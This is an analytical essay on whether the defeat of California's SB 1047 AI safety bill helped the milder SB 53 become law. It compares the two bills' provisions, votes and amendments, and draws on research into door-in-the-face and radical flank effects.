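# Did the Defeat of California's SB 1047 Pave the Way for SB 53?

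## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and what happened to them?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill, making California the first US state with a safety law for frontier models.

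SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was meant to protect the public from automated crime and from AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. It covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, according to the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Developers would have had to test those models, write a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut the models down. They would also have been legally responsible for harm caused by their products.

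SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must report serious safety incidents to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

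In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that champion it and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy and corporate power. The last two also sponsored SB 53, alongside the Secure AI Project. SB 53 was thus a follow-up to SB 1047, with largely the same people asking for less.

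### From introduction to law

The dates below come from the legislative trackers FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) and LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025). "The working group" is the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert panel that Newsom convened when he vetoed SB 1047.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
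| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047 |
| 15 August 2024 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the expert effort |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes an early version of SB 53 |
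| June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| 8 and 17 July 2025 | SB 53 changes twice in Assembly committees |
| 5 September 2025 | Further amendments narrow SB 53 |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53 |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

Both bills lost provisions late in the session. In August 2024, Wiener responded to advice from industry by removing a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, as Bustamante (2024) recounts in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The provisions cut from SB 53 included a requirement for independent audits. Because both bills made late concessions to industry, explaining their different outcomes requires looking at how far those concessions went and who asked for them.

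### The votes

| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

Two of these vote counts differ from those reported elsewhere. Wiener's office announced a 49–15 result on the day of the SB 1047 vote, but the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favour and 16 against. For SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported 57–7, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) lists 59 members in favour. The counts reported elsewhere were probably early tallies, and neither discrepancy changes the outcome of a vote.

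The final Senate votes are the most useful comparison. SB 1047 passed 30–9 and SB 53 passed 29–8, although SB 1047 was far more demanding. The Senate's unanimous vote on SB 53 in May 2025 is less informative because it came before the July and September amendments.

Support grew in the Assembly. Of the sixteen members who voted against SB 1047, twelve still held seats a year later. Five of them (Diane Dixon, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Kate Sanchez and Avelino Valencia) voted for SB 53, two voted against it, and five did not vote. No member who had supported SB 1047 voted against SB 53. But Wiener had not needed those five extra votes in 2024, when SB 1047 received seven more than the 41 votes an ordinary bill needs in the 80-seat Assembly.

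The legislature passed both bills, so the question is why the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Legislators could in principle have overridden the 2024 veto with two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with at least that share but had fallen six votes short of it in the Assembly. The last entry in the bill's history lists consideration of the veto as pending.

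The 48 votes for SB 1047 in 2024 need not mean that 48 members wanted it in force, because a legislator who expects a veto can vote for a bill with little risk that it will become law. In 2025, the Assembly's 59–7 vote on SB 53 was on a text that Newsom's staff had helped to negotiate. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late amendments came out of discussions that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics.

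### The veto message

Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). His main objection was to rules based on a model's size. SB 1047 selected models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them, which Newsom argued could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

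He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He faulted SB 1047 for lacking an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

In the letter, Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. He committed to working with the legislature and outside experts on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation". He probably did not want to close the subject, and supporters of a new bill could now hold him to these statements.

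Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. His objection to size thresholds explains little, because SB 53 also selects models by computing power, at more than 10^26 operations, and then adds a revenue threshold that confines its heaviest duties to the biggest companies. He may have minded the computing threshold less once the duties attached to it were light, or it may never have been decisive. His demand for evidence explains more. The working group was his response to that demand, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, presents the law as building on the group's recommendations. The word "liability" does not appear in the veto letter, although commentators mention liability more than any other difference between the two bills.

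Wiener replied sharply the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, also from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. He said the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed such comments while there was still time to amend it. A year later he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Such thanks are common at signings, but these fit Mebust's account of the September talks and point to a change in procedure between the two years. By Wiener's account, the governor raised his objections in 2024 after the legislature had finished, whereas in 2025 he raised them before it finished.

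### What "paved the way" could mean

The claim that SB 1047 paved the way for SB 53 is counterfactual, meaning it is about what would have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. "Paved the way" could mean at least four such claims, and they need different evidence.

The boldest claim is that SB 1047 was necessary for California to pass a law like SB 53. Another plausible way the state could have passed one is enough to cast doubt on this.

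A weaker claim is that SB 1047 made a law like SB 53 more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a law had a 20% chance of passing by the end of 2025 without SB 1047 and a 50% chance with it. SB 1047 would then have helped a lot without being indispensable. If SB 1047 could not have hurt the law's chances, 20 of those 50 percentage points are cases in which the law would have passed anyway, and the other 30 are cases in which it passed only because of SB 1047. Given only that the law passed, the probability that it depended on SB 1047 is therefore 60% (30 divided by 50). The calculation fails if SB 1047 could also have hurt, for instance by hardening opposition that a modest first bill would never have met.

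SB 1047 might instead have affected when California passed a transparency law. The 2024 fight might have sped up a law that was coming anyway, or it might have delayed one. If Wiener had opened with something like SB 53 in February 2024, Newsom might have signed it that September.

The last possibility, that SB 1047 shaped the content of SB 53, is the easiest to check because the texts can be compared. Both bills include whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). SB 53 used the same term until late amendments changed it to "frontier AI framework", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. These similarities are good evidence that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, but they are no evidence that doing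 so made it more likely to be signed, since it could have succeeded for unrelated reasons.

### Proposal, passage and veto

The phrase "SB 1047's defeat" is also ambiguous about which event might have paved the way for SB 53. It covers Wiener proposing the bill, the legislature passing it, and Newsom vetoing it, and each could have had its own effects.

Proposing the bill started a public argument, gathered a coalition and pushed companies to take sides. Passing it forced the governor to decide whether to sign it. Vetoing it led him to explain himself in writing and to convene the working group. Wiener's statement on the day of the veto shows how easily the effects of these steps can be confused. He called the veto a setback, then said that the debate around the bill had "dramatically advanced" AI safety, that the major AI labs had been forced to get specific about protections, and that groups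 from Hollywood to youth activists had found their voice. He may well have been right, though he had every reason to look for something good in a loss. But everything he listed came from the proposal and the argument over it, and would have happened even if Newsom had signed the bill.

The distinction matters because people usually take the veto as evidence that losing can be useful. If the benefits came from the proposal, then trying was useful but losing didn't contribute.

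Three alternative histories help separate the causes. In one, Wiener spends 2024 on other subjects and never introduces SB 1047. Comparing that history with the actual one gives the combined effect of everything that followed from the bill. This is the comparison that bears on whether SB 1047 was necessary.

In another scenario, SB 1047 dies quietly in committee. This could easily have happened, because the bill went onto the "suspense file" twice, in the Senate in May 2024 and in the Assembly that August. The file is a list of bills held by an appropriations committee, which deliberates in private, then sends some to the full house and keeps the rest indefinitely. The proposal would still have existed, but without the floor votes, the veto letter or the governor's reason for convening experts that September. If the bill had died in May, there would also have been no fight over it that summer,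 whereas most of that fight would still have happened if it had died in August.

In the remaining counterfactual, Newsom signs SB 1047. This isolates the effect of the veto, because the bill is still proposed and passed. With SB 1047 in force, Wiener would have had little reason to write a weaker bill on the same subject, so SB 53 as it stands would almost certainly not exist. The veto was necessary for SB 53, but only in the sense that any bill has to fail before it can be replaced. Comparing the two laws is more useful. Unless a court or Congress had undone it, SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026 and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, neither of which SB 53 does.

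## Was dropping liability enough by itself to win the signature?

The simplest alternative to the claim that SB 1047 paved the way is that SB 53 became law because it required much less. On this view, Newsom would have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 whenever it reached him, and the defeat of SB 1047 the year before contributed nothing. Of the burdens in SB 1047 that are absent from SB 53, liability is usually considered the most important. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for, or face penalties over, harm that one's product causes.

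This account claims that SB 53's milder content was enough to win the signature, and that the bill would have been this mild even without SB 1047's defeat. The first claim is much better supported.

### How the two bills differ

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it went to Newsom, with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as he signed it.

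| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; never release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | None |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages | No new liability |
| Shutdown | Have the ability to shut a model down fully before training it | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
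| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
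| Regulator | New nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new body; the Department of Technology advises on definitions |
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Size of disaster | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
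| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

Most of what SB 53 requires was already in SB 1047, which would have made developers publish a safety plan, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. In SB 1047, these duties supported a broader duty to take reasonable care that a model would not cause a disaster or materially help someone else cause one. A court could therefore have found a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer had fully followed its own plan.

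SB 53 has no such test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the July version, said that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. That remained true of the final law. A large developer with a poor plan complies if the plan covers the required topics and the developer describes it honestly and follows it.

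SB 1047 would have created only a narrow form of liability. Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaching the bill's safety duties. People harmed by an AI system would still have needed to bring their own claims under ordinary law.

### What a violation would have cost

For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, roughly the minimum SB 1047 would have covered, the maximum civil penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation (10% of that cost) and $30 million for a later one (30%). SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a large developer would have to commit ten violations to risk the same $10 million.

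The gap widens as models become more expensive, because SB 1047's caps rose with training costs, while SB 53's cap is fixed. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047's caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. Damages, which the bill did not cap, would have come on top of these penalties.

However, SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only from January 2026, and only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A large developer can incur SB 53's penalty without causing any harm, by failing to publish a required document, reporting an incident late, making a false statement about its safety practices or violating its own framework.

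If a large developer never published a safety plan and nothing went wrong, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order publication under SB 1047, but could not have collected the percentage penalty. Under SB 53, the developer would owe up to $1 million. Another developer might follow a weak plan faithfully, release a model that helps criminals do $600 million of damage to a power grid, and report the incident on time. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that this developer had failed to take reasonable care, and sought penalties and damages, but under SB 53 the state would have nothing to penalise.

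SB 53 penalises large frontier developers for failures of disclosure and broken promises, whether or not anyone dies. The San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum penalty by the 50 casualties in the law's definition of a catastrophe and got $20,000 per life, which misleadingly suggests that the penalty is for causing deaths. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

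### How published plans could still matter in court

SB 53 adds no liability, but it expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place. One of these is a negligence suit, in which an injured person argues that someone owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the injury.

The hard part of such a case against an AI company may be showing what reasonable care required. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide this. If a developer had promised to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge and then skipped the test, an injured person's lawyer could show the jury the promise. The lawyer could also show the jury rivals' plans if they all included a safeguard that the defendant lacked.

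SB 1047 would have written this reasoning into law. It listed relevant but not conclusive evidence of whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with competitors' plans. SB 53 has no such list. Its closest equivalent is a legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding might help a lawyer's argument, but it creates no duty.

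This is not a reliable replacement for what SB 1047 offered. Companies can redact trade secrets from their plans, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. A developer worried about lawsuits can also write a plan that promises little. An injured person would still have to prove that the developer's lapse caused the injury, which could be difficult if a criminal had used the model alongside other tools. A company that followed a respectable plan might even cite it in its defence.

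After SB 53 passed, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stated that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". SB 53 still left AI companies exposed to the lawsuits they already faced, and may have made some of them easier to win.

### How SB 53 changed during 2025

LegiScan lists seven amended versions of SB 53 between February and September. The bill grew in July and shrank in September, and no version made developers liable for harm.

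The February version of SB 53 dealt mainly with CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. Some AI safety advocates were disappointed that it left out the 2024 bill's reporting and auditing requirements, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The Senate passed a broadly similar version 37–0 in May.

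On 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its final report, Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Developers above the computing threshold would have to publish safety plans, release a report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days. Wiener ended one of his messages announcing the change with "No liability". He called the text a working draft and invited suggestions.

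The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter in some respects and looser in others. It added independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but the bill would not require them to have that ability. The committee also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

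The cuts came in two stages. By 2 September, after the bill had left the Appropriations Committee, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of that version for members of the Assembly, still describes protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Legislators removed both provisions on 5 September.

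The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million between the committee's July vote and the final text. Over the same period, the bill was changed to let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models private and send the state confidential summaries. In July, reportable incidents had included any theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. The final law counts such a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that whoever fully controls stolen weights can train away a model's safeguards, which is why critics wanted companies to report thefts before any harm followed.

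A few late changes broadened the bill. They cut the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and they required some basic disclosures from frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

SB 53's cuts to whistleblower protection were serious because they narrowed who is protected. Contractors are not covered, and neither are most employees outside safety roles, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. Covered employees are protected if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which includes disasters that have not happened yet. A comparison table by the San Francisco Public Press therefore repeats a common criticism that goes too far when it lists SB 53 as giving employees no protection before harm occurs.

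### Who asked for the September cuts

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the changes since its July vote were meant "to address opposition concerns". It did not attribute individual cuts to anyone.

The clearest evidence of the governor's involvement comes from a hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener told members that he had worked intensively on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, said the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with both the administration and stakeholders. Both wanted the bill to pass, so they had some reason to advertise the governor's involvement. But they were speaking in public while Newsom still had to decide, and his office could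 easily have corrected a false account.

Companies also took part. Mebust, Wiener's spokesman, told the Public Press that the AI company Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers because they feared bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. His account is the best evidence linking a particular cut to a particular interest, though he did not name the companies.

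The public record contains little more. Four days after the bill's final passage, Wiener said he could not recall many details of the amendments. When the Public Press asked his staff who had worked on individual edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". The newspaper then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff under an exemption that allows withholding but does not require it. The audit provision is even harder to trace, because it was removed during the Appropriations Committee's private deliberations.

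In letters opposing the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected to penalties, to disclosure of sensitive information and to special whistleblower rules for a single industry. The September amendments made concessions on all three. The groups did not get the 60-day period they wanted for correcting violations, however. They also opposed exempting companies by revenue, arguing that small firms can build dangerous models, but the exemption grew. This suggests that the trade groups either did not write the amendments or had to bargain with people who wanted other things.

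Some edits also moved responsibilities to agencies in the governor's administration. Incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services, whereas the July version sent them to the Attorney General, who is separately elected. The Department of Technology took over reviewing the law's definitions, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature. These edits are what one would expect if the governor's staff helped with the drafting, but the evidence is circumstantial, and there could be practical reasons for them.

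### Was liability the concession that mattered?

SB 53's mildness made it easier to accept. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. The Assembly committee's September list for SB 53 names nine opponents, four of which said they would drop their opposition if the bill changed further. Timing may explain part of the drop, since opponents had only two months to respond to the transparency provisions. But even Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer in early September that he was about 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of the month.

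It is much harder to show that liability was the decisive concession. SB 53 also left out the duty of care, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the new regulator. Because Wiener dropped all of these together, comparing the two bills cannot show which omission persuaded Newsom. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which suggests an objection to detailed rules rather than to liability for harm.

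The history of SB 53 also counts against the idea that dropping liability was enough by itself. Liability was gone from the bill by July at the latest, yet negotiators kept cutting other provisions for two more months. If everyone had expected Newsom to sign the July bill, Wiener would have had little reason to give up audits, protection for contractors and nine-tenths of the maximum penalty. His concessions suggest that he did not think the signature was safe, though he may have misjudged how much he needed to concede, or made some of the cuts to win votes in the Assembly or to quieten trade groups.

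Outside observers also had doubts. In early September, after the audit requirement had been dropped, Transformer still described reasons Newsom might refuse to sign. Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had said that the governor needed money from the technology industry. Allies such as the investor Ron Conway might also have persuaded him that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had rejected. These reasons are speculation about Newsom's motives, but they show that well-informed people did not think removing liability had guaranteed his signature.

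A softer bill had not been enough in 2024 either. A month before the veto, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained in *California SB 1047* that the technology lobby had turned the bill from a "watchdog" into a "lapdog". Their main objection was that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a model had caused harm. They overstated the point, since the final text also covered imminent threats, but the bill had become weaker and Newsom vetoed it anyway. A defender of the simple account can reply that SB 1047 was still too strict for him. That is plausible, but the account then depends on Newsom having a limit somewhere between the two bills, and one veto and one signature are not enough to locate it.

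### Why there was a mild bill to sign

Even if Newsom would have signed any bill as mild as SB 53, someone had to write one and get it through the legislature. Legislators have many subjects to choose from, and most harmless proposals never become law. When Wiener presented the final text to the Assembly committee in September, he began with SB 1047, its veto and the working group that followed. He was continuing a project, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, thanked him for "never giving up". The contents of SB 53 alone don't explain why anyone took up the subject in 2025.

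Dropping liability also doesn't explain why the bill grew. If a mild bill was all it took to win the signature, Wiener's safest course was to keep the whistleblower bill that had just passed the Senate with no votes against it. Instead he added requirements for published safety plans, model reports and incident reporting, which gave the industry more to oppose. The timing suggests that the working group's report, which recommended transparency, encouraged him to ask for more than he had in February.

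Those additions could have come from more than one source. Much of their structure matches SB 1047, including the computing threshold and the published plan. But Encode AI (2025), which welcomed the July amendments, said they would also write the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A legislator who had never heard of SB 1047 might have started from those commitments and written something similar. So the form of SB 53 is weaker evidence against the simple account than the decision to expand the bill in July.

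Newsom's staff also negotiated over SB 53's text before the final votes, rather than waiting for a mild bill that he could sign. Governors' staff often negotiate over prominent bills near the end of a session, so the 2024 veto may not have been the reason. But in his veto letter Newsom had promised to work with the legislature on a new approach, and SB 53 was the obvious chance to do so. By September his administration was bargaining over details of a bill based partly on advice he had commissioned, which would have made a second veto awkward to justify.

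The most serious problem with the simple account is that SB 53 may have been mild because SB 1047 was defeated. Wiener proposed a much stricter bill in February 2024 and offered "No liability" only after Newsom had rejected it. If losing taught him to ask for less, then the defeat helped win the signature by making the content milder, and the defeat and the milder content are not competing explanations. They would compete only if Wiener or another legislator would have written a modest transparency bill without first losing with an ambitious one.

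## Did refusing a large request make the smaller one easier to grant?

The defeat of SB 1047 could have helped SB 53 pass even if it had no effect on SB 53's text. People who have just turned down a large request are often more willing to grant a smaller one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. If this happened here, Newsom and other sceptics accepted SB 53 partly because they had rejected SB 1047, and they would have resisted SB 53 more if it had come first.

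The door-in-the-face effect is the extra approval a small request gains because people have first refused a larger one. It is easy to confuse with the effect of SB 53 simply requiring less than SB 1047, since a mild bill should win more approval than a strict one even among people who have never heard of the strict one. Experimenters can isolate the door-in-the-face effect by making only the small request to a control group. No such comparison is available for Governor Newsom, who saw both bills.

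### The zoo experiment

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues described the effect in 1975, after an experiment with 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked some students only to accompany a group of boys from a juvenile detention centre on a two-hour visit to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They asked other students first to volunteer at the centre for two hours a week over two years. After these students refused, the experimenters asked them to go on the zoo visit instead, and 50% agreed.

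The remaining students heard a description of the two-year job but only had to decide about the zoo. Of these, 25% agreed, so hearing about the bigger request did little to increase agreement unless the student had refused it.

In another of Cialdini's experiments, the effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. Refusing one requester can even make people less likely to agree to another's request, as Snyder and Cunningham found in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked people to answer 30 questions for a public service organisation. Among people who had first received a large request from a different organisation, 22% agreed, compared with 33% of those who had received no earlier request.

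The original finding has held up better than many from its period. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the zoo experiment in Germany and got rates of agreement close to those of 1975 (*Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century*). They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

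### How large the effect is

The average effect across all the experiments that followed is much smaller than Cialdini's. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, reports a correlation of .14 between using the technique and getting people to agree, across 89 comparisons. The correlation with whether people then did what was asked is .08, across 53 comparisons. An earlier meta-analysis found correlations of .126 for agreement and .052 for behavior, and the second was too small to distinguish from zero.

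A correlation of zero would mean the technique made no difference. If about half of all the people in a study say yes, a correlation of .14 means that roughly 57% agree after refusing a large request and 43% agree when they hear only the smaller one. A correlation of .08 means 54% and 46%. Cialdini's original result is equivalent to a correlation of about .35.

Signing a bill is an act, so the figure for behaviour fits Newsom's decision better than the one for verbal agreement. Suppose the average effect applied fully to him and raised SB 53's chances of being signed from 46% to 54%. If the effect could only help, there would be about a 15% chance (8 divided by 54) that a signed SB 53 would not have been signed without it. With the figures for verbal agreement, a rise from 43% to 57%, that chance would be about 25% (14 divided by 57). The starting percentages are invented, but an effect of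 average size would probably have been a minor cause.

Even the average may not apply, depending on the conditions. *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, 2011) lists these conditions, drawing on single experiments and four meta-analyses, two of them by the communication researchers O'Keefe and Hale. The same person should make both requests, face to face and one after the other. Both requests should benefit the same people and serve a social cause, because the technique works less well for someone pursuing a private interest.

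The second request also has to come soon after the first, according to *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984). In a restaurant experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues, waitresses offered tea or coffee to diners who had declined dessert. Offering it immediately increased the number who accepted, but waiting three minutes did not.

### Returning a concession, or seeing a contrast

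Cialdini explained his result by reciprocity. A requester who moves from a large request to a small one appears to make a concession, and the other person feels obliged to return it by saying yes. The rival explanation is perceptual contrast, in which an afternoon at the zoo seems small to someone who has just been thinking about two years of weekly shifts.

If SB 53 benefited from reciprocity, it mattered that Wiener visibly retreated. If it benefited from contrast instead, it only had to look light next to SB 1047, and another senator's bill might have benefited just as much.

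Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, tried to separate the two explanations. They telephoned 77 American undergraduates and asked them for two hours of unpaid work at a mental health agency. Some students heard only this request. Others heard it after refusing a two-year commitment. In two other groups, both requests were for two hours, but the caller described the second as easier for the student in one group and as less useful to the caller in the other.

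| What the student heard | Agreed | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the small request | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| A two-year request, then the small one | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| A second request that was easier for the student | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| A second request that was less useful to the caller | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Reducing the burden on the student worked as well as the full technique, while a sacrifice by the caller made no statistically detectable difference. This favours contrast over reciprocity as the explanation. But each group had only about 20 students, and the control group never heard the work called easy, a description that may have been persuasive by itself.

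The contrast explanation doesn't fit Cialdini's own data well, since students who only heard about the two-year job should also have found the zoo trip small by comparison. Miller and colleagues replied that people may have to consider and refuse the large request before it becomes a standard of comparison. *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face* (Tusing and Dillard, 2000) raises a problem for the reciprocity explanation, reporting two studies in which people saw these exchanges as helping someone rather than bargaining.

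Other explanations attribute the effect to guilt, or to the wish not to look uncaring. Terrier and colleagues tested these by having an experimenter ask 168 women at the University of Provence to help a charity on one Saturday. Of the women who heard only that request, 28.6% agreed, compared with 52.4% of those who had first refused to give up every weekend for a year. The rate rose to 73.8% when the experimenter had said, while making the large request, that it was hard to understand why some people refused. When the experimenter had instead said that refusing was understandable, the rate was 31.0%, close to that for the Saturday request alone.

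On the day of the veto, Wiener accused Newsom of contradicting himself rather than telling him that his refusal was understandable. Newsom also had some reason to worry about looking uncaring. Transformer reported polling in which most of his Democratic constituents did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and suggested that signing SB 53 could help him nationally if he ran for president in 2028. A politician's wish to repair his image can outlast a student's, because opponents can bring up an old veto for years. This image-repair version of the door-in-the-face account applies best to politics, although the polls would have given Newsom a motive to sign an AI safety bill even if he had never vetoed one.

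### Radical flanks

Sociologists describe a similar possibility in social movements, the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. In the US civil rights movement, according to the sociologist Herbert Haines, the rise of radical Black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. SB 1047 could have helped SB 53 in the same way, by making it look reasonable in comparison.

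Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group was radical, participants supported the moderate group more, saw it as less extreme and identified with it more.

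This result gives limited support to the idea that SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg varied the radical group's tactics separately from its aims. The moderates looked better when the radical group destroyed property, but not when it demanded more radical change. Wiener used ordinary legislative tactics in 2024. Only his demands were unusual, and even those were mild enough to pass both houses.

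Later research also focuses on protest. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, greater awareness of the group was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave people fake newspaper articles about movements that were entirely nonviolent, entirely violent or mixed. In their first experiment, about catering at a British university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, about fracking in the United States, it reduced support for the radicals. Kane (2025), who set out to replicate the first experiment, describes the evidence on radical flanks as mixed.

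*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderate climate activists gain support by actively distancing themselves from radical ones. Wiener did something similar with his "No liability" message of July 2025, but he was distancing himself from his own earlier position.

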